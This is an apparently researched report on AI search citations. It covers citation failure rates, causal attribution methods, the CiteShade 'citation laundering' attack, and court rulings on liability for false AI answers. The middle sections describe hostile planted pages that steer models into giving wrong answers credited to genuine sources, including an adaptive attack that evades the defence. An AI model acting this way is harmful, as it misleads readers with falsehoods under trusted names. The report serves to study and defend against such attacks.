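The researchers could fetch only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses, which accounted for 63.2% of the citations. After they removed unusable text, about 60% of the citations remained. The fidelity failure rate for all citations could therefore be anywhere from 18%, if every unscored citation was faithful, to 58%, if every one failed.

Seo and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs, which tend to score badly on suitability, often blocked their program. But the program also failed on PDFs, which are often official reports or research papers, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving these out makes suitability look worse. PDFs made up 16.8% of GPT-5's citations, so its true suitability failure rate may be lower than 8.0%. It is unknown whether the missing pages make fidelity look better or worse.

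The researchers also read the pages after the models had answered, so an accurate citation may look false if the page changed in between. Their program kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so it may have cut off the passage a model used in a long report or law.

One small OpenAI model made all the judgments. It gave OpenAI's own models the worst fidelity scores, so there is no obvious sign that it favored them. Seo and colleagues accept that another judge could produce different absolute rates, but they put more trust in the comparisons between providers. For fidelity, those comparisons are less reliable because the judge received different texts for different providers.

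### Links that the researchers could not reach

Seo and colleagues call a link a phantom citation if their program could never reach it. The rate was 15.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the other eight models ranged from 2.1% to 5.0%. The similar rates for the two Google models suggest a shared cause, which could be Gemini's redirect links rather than Google's index. Gemini supplies redirect addresses instead of the pages' own, and the researchers' program had to follow each redirect to open the page. An expired or slow redirect could have looked like a missing page.

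Most phantom citations probably did not lead to websites that had disappeared. The paper counts about 76,000 phantom citations, but its fetching errors include only about 2,000 citations whose domain had expired or could not be found. The paper doesn't report a check against a public archive, so the rates don't separate invented addresses from ones that used to work.

Seo and colleagues trace one case in detail. GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment on a website that had gone offline in June 2025, about nine months before the test. They write that the model produced the address from its training data, but they also point out that the link carried a tag from OpenAI's search system, which makes an outdated index at least as likely an explanation.

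## Removing one source at a time to find which drove the answer

An AI answer may cite one page but take its claim from another. Suppose an answer wrongly states that England won Euro 2024 and cites UEFA's page, which names Spain as the winner. An auditor comparing the two will find a fidelity failure and probably conclude that the model misread the page. But if the retrieved set also included a hostile page claiming that England won, the model may have taken the claim from there and cited UEFA instead. In that case, the error came from a page in the index that the answer doesn't cite.

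A tester can look for the source that led to the error by removing one source at a time, generating the answer again, and measuring how much it changes. This works well when a single page caused the error and badly when several pages make the same false claim.

### Why citations and claims come apart

A language model produces a citation mark the way it produces any other word, by predicting what comes next. Similar wording can be enough to make it cite a passage. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a small open model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case the model still answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, but moved the citation from an article about Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

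The citation moved for 13% of claims (145 of 1,123) on Wikipedia-based questions and for 3% on questions based on other web pages. Some of these moves may be reasonable, since four words can contain the whole fact, in which case the altered passage would support the claim. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer word mattered less than they had expected. When they strengthened the parts involved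 in citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the answers hardly changed.

A model may therefore cite sources partly in parallel with answering. The evidence is limited because the researchers studied one model, mostly with one document at a time, and didn't trace how it produces its answers.

A claim may also come from the model's memory rather than from a retrieved page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and repeated the question. A model that still gave the original fact must have answered from memory. Six open models did so for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims. The four largest cited a passage for 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about as often as for claims they had taken from the passages.

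### A wrong answer credited to a trusted source

*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether an attacker can exploit this gap. The experiment used six small open models and two sets of 100 questions that require facts from more than one source. One question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The correct answer is yes, and the attacker wanted the model to answer no.

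Each question came with three sources, one of which the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to give a chosen wrong answer and credit it to a particular genuine source. That source supported the correct answer and was meant to contain no evidence for the wrong one. Guo calls this attack citation laundering.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Guo's reference model, gave the chosen wrong answer to 1 of 100 questions without an attack and to 68 with the strongest version of the attack, which gives the model no instructions. Only 13 answers were both wrong and credited to the chosen source, so making the model repeat a falsehood was much easier than controlling which source it credited. The table gives the results for all six models on the same 100 questions.

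| Model | Cited the genuine source without an attack | Wrong answer under attack | Wrong answer credited to the genuine source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25 | 68 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 | 85 | 64 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41 | 88 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 80 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 91 | 30 |

Guo concludes that models that cite more are more exposed. This is trivially true of Qwen2-VL-2B, which hardly ever cites and so can rarely credit the wrong source. Among the other five models, when the attack is a bare false statement, the simplest version, credited wrong answers rise from 6 to 33 in the same order as the citation rates. For the strongest version, the rank correlation across the five models is zero. The finding is plausible, but a model's citation rate is a poor guide to how it will respond to a well-written hostile page.

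### A measure of influence

To find out which source drove an answer, Guo compares the model's probabilities for its possible answers with and without each source:

Δᵢ = KL(p(·|Q, S) ‖ p(·|Q, S∖Sᵢ))

Q is the question, S is the full set of sources, and S∖Sᵢ is the same set without source i. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

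KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / r(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The result is zero if removing the source changes nothing, and grows as the two distributions differ more. In practice, Guo calculates it word by word through the answer and leaves out the citation marks, so that it measures the source's influence on what the answer claims.

The causal citation gap is the largest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited source b:

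gap = maxᵢ Δᵢ − Δ_b

The gap is zero if the answer cites its most influential source. In the Euro 2024 example, suppose the model has three pages and only two possible answers. All the probabilities are assumed.

| Page removed | Probability of "England" | Probability of "Spain" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| UEFA's page, which the answer cites | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Al Jazeera's page | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
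| The hostile page | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.63 |

For the hostile page, the calculation is:

0.80 · ln(0.80/0.02) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.98) ≈ 2.95 − 0.32 = 2.63

The gap is 2.63 − 0.01 = 2.62, so the answer credits UEFA for a claim that depends almost entirely on the hostile page.

The example also exposes a weakness. Removing UEFA's page makes the false answer more likely, so the page was pulling the model toward the truth, yet its Δ is still positive. The divergence counts any change, whichever way the source was pushing. When the tester already knows which wrong answer y to look for, a second measure avoids this:

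ln p(y|Q, S) − ln p(y|Q, S∖Sᵢ)

The formula's result is positive only if the source made the wrong answer more likely. The preprint prints the formula with the sign reversed but describes it correctly. In the example, the result is 3.69 for the hostile page, −0.06 for UEFA's and −0.10 for Al Jazeera's.

### How often the hostile source was the cause

Guo reports that the hostile source had the most influence in every measured case. The measurements covered 20 wrong answers from the reference model for each of five simpler versions of the attack, but none for the strongest version. On the second measure, the hostile source averaged between 3.9 and 4.8, while the other sources stayed close to zero.

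The result is less clear for the strongest version. Of its 13 wrong answers credited to the genuine source, the hostile source had the most influence in only 5, and the genuine source had the most in 7. The two results probably differ because this count uses the divergence, which includes every kind of change.

Guo treats those seven citations as honest, which seems too generous. Nearly all of the cited sources contained no evidence for the wrong answers, so the answers are unlikely to have come from them. The sources may have influenced the wording or made the model less sure of the falsehood, and either effect would show up in the divergence as influence. The true number of laundered answers is therefore probably between 5 and 13 in 100.

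### Checking support or deleting sources

Guo had a separate language model check whether the cited page supported the claim. The model rejected 11 of the 13 wrong answers credited to the genuine source, but it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack. Many of its mistakes were on sentences that name a source without making a claim.

That error rate may be due more to this checker than to the method, since the judge that Seo and colleagues used usually agreed with human raters. Guo also correctly objects that a support check can't find the page responsible, because it reads only the cited page. This matters to auditors, who need to know where a bad answer came from, but not to developers who only want to stop bad answers.

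Abbas and colleagues found that support checkers couldn't distinguish claims the model remembered from claims it based on the passages. They attribute this to the method, because a model answering from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with it. In their test, however, the cited passages contradicted the remembered claims, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. Their conclusion is more convincing for ordinary use, where the cited page often agrees with the model's memory and there is no contradiction to detect.

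If an answer's causal citation gap exceeds a threshold, Guo's alternative flags the answer, removes the most influential source and has the model answer again. The two defences compare as follows against the strongest attack on the reference model.

| Defence | Credited wrong answers caught (of 13) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Support check | 11 | 59% of answers with citations, without an attack |
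| Source deletion | 6 | 15% of answers with citations |

Removing one source at a time worked better against a cruder version of the attack that openly instructs the model, catching 10 of 13 cases with a 6% false-alarm rate. The second attempt restored the correct answer in about 40% of the flagged cases. With no attack, the defence left the model's accuracy unchanged at 46%.

The defence works much less well on models that cite heavily. The threshold is meant to let 95% of ordinary answers pass. It was zero on the reference model, but on Qwen3-4B it had to be 101.8, which was too high to catch any attacks. A threshold of zero on such models produced false alarms in 28% to 45% of cases. One reason may be that the questions need facts from two sources, so an answer can properly cite one source when the other had more influence, and the gap will still be positive.

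An attacker can also gain from knowing about the defence. When Guo adapted the hostile source so that the answer depended more on the cited one, credited wrong answers rose from 13 to 21 in 100 without the defence, and from 7 to 12 with it.

### Several pages with the same falsehood

Removing one source at a time fails badly when a second page repeats the false claim. Suppose the index returns two hostile pages along with pages from UEFA and Al Jazeera, and the model gives "England" a probability of 0.90. The remaining numbers are again assumed.

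| Pages removed | Probability of "England" | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| UEFA's page, which the answer cites | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Al Jazeera's page | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Either hostile page | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Both hostile pages | 0.02 | 3.20 |

Removing either hostile page changes little because the other still supplies the claim. Removing UEFA's page now has the largest effect, so the gap is zero and the citation appears to name the source that drove the answer. *CiteShade* used only one hostile source per question, but copies are common on the web, where networks such as Pravda publish the same story on many sites. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes the same problem in long documents, where masking a fact may not change the answer if a copy appears elsewhere.

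In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted five false texts for each question in large collections, retrieved 50 texts, and used several methods to find the five most responsible for the answer.

| Method | Planted texts found | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one text at a time | 24–34% | 19–33 seconds |
| Asking the model which texts it used | 62–74% | Under 1 second |
| Giving the model each text alone | 76–87% | About 2 seconds |
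| TracLLM | 79–89% | 96–144 seconds |

TracLLM builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It adds the sources one by one in different orders and averages how much each source changes the result when added. If two hostile pages are identical, whichever is added first causes the false answer and the second changes nothing. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of ½, whereas removing one page at a time gives both a score of 0.

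Trying every order of 50 texts would take far too long, so TracLLM scores groups of texts, discards the weakest, splits the rest in half and repeats until single texts remain. It averages only the largest fifth of each group's contributions, because adding a text often has no effect until another text is present.

Giving the model each text alone is far faster and almost as accurate here, because each planted text was enough to cause the error by itself. This method fails when the answer combines several texts. If one page states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. In a test with two false texts that worked only together, giving the model each text alone found 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91%.

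Asking the model which texts drove its answer takes little compute, but its reply is unreliable when a hostile page has already misled it. With the stronger GPT-4o, this method found 78% to 88% of the planted texts, about as many as TracLLM, but only 37% to 55% when the planted texts also tried to avoid being cited.

### Looking inside the model

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that traces an answer to its sources without removing documents one at a time. MIRAGE first compares the model's prediction for each word of the answer with all the documents and with none, to find the words that depend on them. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the document words that influenced each of those answer words.

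In one example, an answer stated that entering a code prevents false alarms, but the cited document explained only how to stop an alarm that was already sounding. Both the model and an automated support checker attributed the claim to that document, while MIRAGE did not attribute it to any document.

MIRAGE agreed with human judgments in 79% to 87% of cases on average, depending on its settings. This is only indirect evidence that MIRAGE finds causes, because the humans judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether it caused the answer. MIRAGE also requires access to the model's internal workings, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

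None of these methods deals well with claims the model makes from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removing single passages could distinguish these claims from ones based on the passages. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random pair of claims, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without all the passages scored 0.79 on average, which the researchers still consider too low to act on.

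Duplicate pages make this harder. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends single deletion with a rule that attributes a claim to the model's memory if no single deletion makes the claim less likely. If two hostile pages contain the same falsehood, deleting either one may not make it less likely, so the rule could attribute the falsehood to the model's memory when it came from the web.

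### Who can run the test

Guo's measure requires control over which retrieved sources the model sees and access to the model's word probabilities. The company running a product usually has both, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. The measure also takes one run with the full set of sources and another for each source removed. ChatGPT gathered about 43 web addresses per prompt in the conversations Amani and colleagues studied, so testing each one would take about 44 runs.

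An auditor can use this method without the probabilities. Wang and colleagues also ran TracLLM on GPT-4o-mini by comparing the wording of its answers, and it found 90% of the planted instructions. It is harder to work without control over which pages are retrieved. A developer using OpenAI's search could leave one site off the list of approved domains, but the search might return another page in its place, and that page could change the answer. Testers who publish their own pages can include invented markers like those Liu and colleagues used, which can link a page to an answer without removing any pages.

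### The document responsible and the party at fault

Even a perfect deletion test identifies only the document that drove the answer. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke on Reddit had reached the model. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can pick out such a comment, but finding it doesn't settle whether the search should have ranked the joke lower or the model should have recognized it as a joke.

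*CiteShade* includes some evidence against both the model and the index. All six models received the same hostile sources along with the correct evidence, and between 48% and 91% of their answers were wrong. Guo had selected those sources for their effect on the reference model, yet four of the other five models did worse. A better index would have helped too, but keeping such pages out may be difficult. In a collection of about 500 documents, an ordinary search program placed the hostile page among its top five results for 97% of the questions. The rate could be much lower on the real web, where far more pages compete and a commercial index can also consider a site's reputation.

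Fault for the misplaced citation is easier to assign than fault for the false claim. An index can return a hostile page, but the model or the program around it attributes the page's claim to UEFA. The company that runs the model and the program is best placed to check that attribution before a reader sees it.

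## Court rulings on who answers for AI search results

To determine whether a company is liable for a false citation in an AI answer, courts usually have to decide whether the answer is the company's own statement or a display of other people's pages, for which search engines have long had some protection. Courts in Munich and Hamburg have treated AI answers as the operator's own statements, while a Berlin court has treated them as a new format for search results. American courts don't seem to have settled the question.

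Suppose a blog falsely reports that a referee took a bribe, and an AI answer repeats the claim and cites the blog. The answer summarizes the page accurately, but the page is false. If the answer instead cites a newspaper that correctly reported that investigators had cleared the referee, the answer misrepresents its source.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It protects a search engine that links to the blog. Whether it covers a sentence written by a model depends on who "provided" that sentence.

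Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that a system's protection from liability depends on whether it is extractive, meaning it only quotes, or abstractive, meaning it writes new sentences. A system that only quotes a blog has a good claim to protection because every word came from the blogger, while a model that invents a bribery allegation has a much weaker claim. A search-augmented model is harder to classify because it writes its own sentences based on other people's pages.

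Lemley, a law professor, reports that ChatGPT 3.5 invented a claim that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written academic articles on trade secrets, which may be why the model linked him to the subject. Section 230 shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so it is hard to see how it would apply if no outside author ever made the accusation.

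If protection depends on design, a product that copies the blog's accusation word for word might be safer in court than one that summarizes it and warns that no other source confirms it. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and ask courts to consider which designs their decisions will encourage. A 2023 Senate bill proposed the simpler approach of excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether.

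Two recent rulings on other online services reached different results under Section 230. Goldman, in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, describes a case in which Section 230 blocked the claims because a user had created all the harmful content. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let a case against Instagram proceed. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) explains that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from what its users had posted. An AI answer resembles both cases because it draws on other people's pages, but the company's model writes the text.

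### Two American cases against Google

In late 2024, customers began canceling contracts with Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. According to the company's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the customers had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that Wolf River blames both the AI Overview and Google's autocomplete.

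According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint also alleges that none of the pages the overview linked to reported such a lawsuit. If so, Google can't easily argue that it only displayed what those pages said. The claim may still have come from a retrieved page that the overview didn't cite.

No court had ruled on that question by January 2026, when a federal judge sent Wolf River's case against Google back to state court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. Wolf River had served its complaint in March 2025 with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages.

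In the other case, Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a conservative activist alleges that Google's former chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss, so the claims can proceed, but Starbuck still has to prove them. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. The article doesn't mention Bard citing any pages.

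Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him and that the chatbot said so. The parties had not yet gathered evidence, and the judge declined to rule out that the chatbot could understand its own programming. That may be the right approach to a motion to dismiss, but a chatbot's account of its own design is very weak evidence of what caused its false answers.

### The German rulings

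German courts have gone further, although all four of their decisions came in fast-track proceedings for temporary orders.

In the first case, a group of doctors objected to how an AI Overview described penis enlargement surgery. They relied on competition law, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. The Frankfurt Regional Court refused their request on September 10, 2025, because the overview was not false when read as a whole. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges nevertheless thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business.

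Two weeks later, Hamburg's regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) issued an order in a case about Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had told a user on X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government, citing the news program *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Grok's operator had the burden of proof but offered no evidence about the funding, so the court treated the claim as false.

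The Hamburg court held that the operator had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. It added that users were likely to trust the statements because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. The order doesn't discuss what the named sources contained. Grok may have misread them, found the claim elsewhere or made it up, but the operator would have been liable regardless. The published copy lists the order's finality as unknown.

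The most detailed reasoning is in LG München I (2026), decided on May 28. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered yes, saying the shop was known for dubious practices. It linked two publishing companies to unrelated firms and accused them of luring customers into subscription traps. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publishers.

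Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which under German law has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. It also argued that readers could check the links, and that unhappy customers had made some of the same complaints in online reviews. The court rejected these arguments for several reasons:

- The overview gave its own answer, with its own structure and advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
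- Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it, whereas a search engine can't check every page on the web.
- People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
- The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages over a claim that those pages never made.

The court prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By then, Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court issued the order anyway, because the system could produce the old claims again. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

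Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the technology in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The published judgment omits the search company's name, but the features it describes match Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The search company argued that it only summarized other websites. The court agreed, holding that users recognize the answers as summaries of search results and that the search company neither controls their content nor influences which sources they use.

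The two rulings are compatible because the Berlin case was about trademarks. The perfume company had to show that the search company was using the brand names in its own commercial communication, which is a different test from whether a false statement counts as the search company's own. But the Berlin court's description of the technology is doubtful. The search company decides how the index ranks pages and how the model uses them, even if it doesn't write each answer.

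### When the cause of the error matters

The origin of the disputed claim varied from case to case.

| Case | Did the cited pages make the claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf River | No, according to the complaint | Back in state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck | No cited pages reported | Motion to dismiss denied |
| Frankfurt | No false claim found | Injunction refused |
| Hamburg | The order doesn't discuss it | Temporary injunction |
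| Munich | Not the link to the other companies | Temporary injunction; Google plans to appeal |
| Berlin | Yes, they compared the imitations with the brands | Injunction refused |

Whether the error came from the page or the summary matters most when the operator claims to be passing on someone else's information. The operator has a better argument under Section 230 if the AI answer accurately repeats the blogger's accusation against the referee than if it misreports the newspaper article that cleared the referee, because in the second case nobody else made the accusation.

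Summarizing a source accurately may not protect a company from liability in Germany. LG München I also held Google responsible for complaints that may have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them. By that reasoning, a company could be liable for the referee story even if its model reported the blog's claims accurately.

Whether the model or the index is at fault matters much less when one company runs both. The Munich court inferred, without relying on a test, that the law firm's warning would hardly have appeared among ordinary search results, and certainly not first. If it is right, the AI system either searched differently or chose its sources badly. The court didn't need to decide which, because Google was responsible for the whole overview. The injunction also didn't require proof that Google was careless, although a claim for damages might.

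The cause of a false answer can also matter less once someone has reported it, because the operator can correct or block the answer without finding out which component failed. The Munich court considered whether the duty to check an overview might begin only with such a report, but the publishers had already sent one by email and through Google's online form. In the Berlin case, the perfume company expressly didn't rely on a failure to act after notice.

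### The case for and against liability

The best argument for holding operators liable is that they can do something about false answers and the people harmed usually can't. Wolf River can't correct an overview or find out which pages the model read. A warning to check the links does little to help the company, because a customer who believes the answer may cancel without clicking. The Munich court pointed out that an overview would be far less useful if readers had to check every source themselves.

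Operators can reasonably reply that checking is harder than the Munich court suggests. An automated judge as accurate as the one in Seo and colleagues' study would still make many mistakes across millions of answers, and it would miss a false page that the model summarized correctly. Companies that fear lawsuits might stop answering questions about people and businesses, including those with true but unflattering answers. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence.

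These arguments support treating the two kinds of error differently. An operator has little excuse for an accusation that appears in none of its sources, because it can check the answer against them. When the model accurately reports and clearly attributes a false claim, the operator may have no way of knowing that the page is wrong, so liability that begins only after the operator is notified seems fairer. Neither Section 230 nor the Munich ruling makes exactly this distinction.

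### When another company supplies the search results

None of these rulings decides who is liable when the model company buys its search results, as OpenAI may do from Microsoft's Bing. The Munich court's reasoning would probably still apply to the model company, because it writes the answer and receives at least part of the text it would need to check it. Under the reasoning in LG Hamburg, a business that puts another company's model on its website might also be liable, because that court held the operator responsible for presenting the statements on its account.

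The index supplier is better protected from liability if it only returns links and extracts, because that is close to ordinary search. It might lose some of that protection if it uses its own model to summarize pages before passing them on. It is unclear whether a complaint to the model company counts as notice to the supplier, which may be the only one able to remove the page from the index. The model company could still block the page's address in its own product.

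If a court orders the model company to pay damages over the referee story, the company may try to recover the money from its supplier, and the cause of the error would matter again. The model company would probably need the retrieved set to show that the supplier had returned the false blog. The supplier could use the same record to show that it had also returned the newspaper's report.

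## How to assign a harmful citation to model or index

To recover damages from its search supplier, a model company would probably have to show that the index caused the bad citation. To trace a single citation, it can rerun each stage of the search and see where the bad page came in. To explain a failure rate, it can replace the model and the index one at a time and see how the rate changes. Most studies of bad citations did neither, usually because the researchers couldn't control or see what the search returned.

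### What each study can show

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | What the researchers saw | What the results can implicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Each product as sold | The question | Answers and cited pages | The whole product |
| Luo and colleagues | Each product as sold | Keywords, questions or pasted addresses | Answers, links and source lists | The whole product, or the model and its safety checks when the user pasted the address |
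| Rao and colleagues | The questions | The model or agent | Links and archived copies | An invented or outdated address, but not reliably which |
| *SafeSearch* (planted pages) | The question and, in the simplest agent, the search results | The model and the program around it | Answers and everything the model read | The model or the program |
| *Don't Blindly Trust It* | The agent | What its searches returned | Answers and search results | The search results |
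| Alyukov and colleagues | The questions, and GPT-4o in two products | The search and the program around the model | Answers and links | Microsoft's index or program, for the Pravda links |
| Liu and colleagues | The questions and platforms | Whether a post existed and which site carried it | Answers before and after, links and markers | The post behind a claim, and the site that carried it |
| Seo and colleagues | The questions | The provider, and the model within each provider | Answers and about 60% of the citations' pages | The provider as a whole, or the model if both of a provider's models share an index |
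| Guo | The question, the model and the other sources | One source removed | The model's word probabilities | The document behind an answer |

The most tightly controlled studies mostly used search programs that the researchers had built themselves. *SafeSearch* left out commercial search agents because its test has to intercept the search tool, although the companies' own testers could intercept it. None of these studies pairs two real indexes with two models and counts the harmful citations, so none can divide a failure rate between model and index.

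### Seven steps for one bad citation

Suppose a user asks, "Where can I buy tickets for the final?" and the answer cites a fake ticket shop. An investigator with access to the log, the index and the model can trace the citation in seven steps. Ideally, the investigator starts the same day, before the page or the search results change.

1. Check that the page exists and that the search returned it, as for a dead link. If the shop's address is missing from a complete log, the index isn't at fault. If it is there, the index supplied the page, but the model's query may be the reason.

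2. Check that the page supports the sentence. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) follows the same order, recording whether a page opens before a model judges whether it supports the claim. That judge also looks for contradictions, claims more specific than the source, and reversed cause and effect. If the answer calls the shop an official seller and the shop's page doesn't, the model added the claim. If the page does make the claim, the model repeated it accurately but shouldn't have trusted it.

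3. Run the user's own words through the index that the product used. This shows what the search would have returned if the model had left the question alone.

4. Run the model's rewritten query through the same index. The model may have searched for "cheap final tickets no queue". Any steady difference from the results in step 3 comes from the rewording.

5. Look for better pages in the retrieved set. If it included the organizer's own ticket page, the model had a safe choice and didn't take it. If it didn't, the investigator can search the index for that page by its exact title. If the page turns up, the query or the ranking kept it from the model. If it doesn't, the index probably lacks it. If no genuine seller has a page at all, this is a data void, and the model should have said that it found no reliable seller.

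6. Supply a verified page and see whether the model uses it. The investigator first replaces the fake shop with the organizer's page, in the same position, and asks again. If the answer is still wrong, the model is at fault for that error, since it had the right page. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examines errors of this kind, which occur even when relevant evidence is available. If the answer is now right, the model can read a good page but may not be able to choose one, so the investigator should also give it both pages together and, as Huang suggests, vary their positions.

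7. Repeat the run. A failure that occurs in nine runs out of ten is easier to trace than one that occurs once. But ten clean runs don't prove that the problem has gone. A product that fails 26% of the time would still pass all ten about one time in 20.

Steps 3 and 4 are most informative together.

| Do the user's words return the fake shop? | Does the model's query return it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
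| Yes | Yes | The index supplies the shop with either wording |
| No | Yes | The rewording brought the shop in, but the index still ranked it |
| Yes | No | The shop probably came from another query, or the results have changed |
| No | No | The results have changed, the log lacks a query, or the address didn't come from the search |

When only the model's query returns the bad page, fault depends on the kind of page. A fake shop is a bad result for any query, so the index shares the fault. But if the model searches for personal stories about a medicine and the index returns a patient's blog, that result fits the query. If the answer then cites the blog for a safe dose, the model is at fault.

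### When the model searches several times

One bad result can send all the later searches in the wrong direction. The log then contains several poor queries and pages, only one of which caused the others.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) measured how hard it is to find the search that introduced an error. They planted a known error in the results of one search, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They then tested whether several diagnostic methods could identify that search. In 51 of these runs, the error was a false fact in the results of the second search.

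| Method | Found the right search |
|---|---|
| Blame the earliest search whose results lack the answer | 0% |
| Have a language model read the log | 49% |
| Restore the correct pages for one search and keep the others as they were | 59% |
| Restore the correct pages for one search and let the agent redo the later ones | 14% |

The difference between 49% and 59% could easily be chance. Every method also had the correct answer to work from, which an investigator may not have. The questions were puzzles that take several searches, and the agents used small models, so the rates could be quite different for commercial products.

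The figure is probably only 14% because the method tests the earliest search first. If the agent restarts after the first search, it also repeats the second one and gets clean results. The answer improves, so the method attributes the error to the first search. An investigator who restores one page should therefore keep every other search result unchanged.

### What repeated runs of Reddit Answers show

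In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) used repeated runs to look for the source of variation in Reddit Answers, a feature that searches Reddit's posts and writes an answer from them. They took 10,000 questions from 20 communities, half large and half small, and asked each question three times, about five hours apart. They compared the answers to the same question in pairs.

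| | Large communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Near-identical text when the sources were identical | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Near-identical text when the sources differed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

"Near-identical" means a similarity score above 0.990, where 1 is a perfect match. The typical pair of answers scored about 0.9, so many pairs that fell short of this cutoff were still much alike.

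Goyal and colleagues' results support the claim that the text usually stays the same when the sources do. But in small communities, about a quarter of the pairs with identical sources still differed noticeably in their text, so the model seems to add some variation of its own. The results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that essentially all of the variation comes from which documents the system retrieves.

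The results also don't show that the index caused the sources to change. The system may have written a different query each time, or the model may have picked different posts from the same results. The researchers saw only the sources each answer listed. The answers quoted about 97% of the comments they listed, so the lists may be closer to what the model chose than to everything the search returned. Saved answers would produce the same pattern, because a saved answer repeats both its sources and its text, but the researchers describe each answer as freshly written.

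Even if retrieval did cause all the variation between runs, it might not cause the errors. An index that ranks a fake ticket shop first every time adds no variation but contributes to every failure. The same is true of a model that misreads the same page every time.

The study is observational, as its authors acknowledge. A company can test the cause directly by first rerunning only the model on the same retrieved set, so that any variation in the answers comes from the model. It can then rerun only the search with the same query, and any variation in the results comes from the index.

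### A swap test for failure rates

To measure how much of a product's failure rate comes from the model and how much from the index, a tester needs to run each of two models with each of two indexes, because tracing one citation doesn't show this. In this example, the current product uses model A with index X, and model B and index Y are the possible replacements. The table gives the assumed share of answers that cite a harmful page for each combination.

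| | Index X | Index Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 15% |
| Model B | 10% | 5% |

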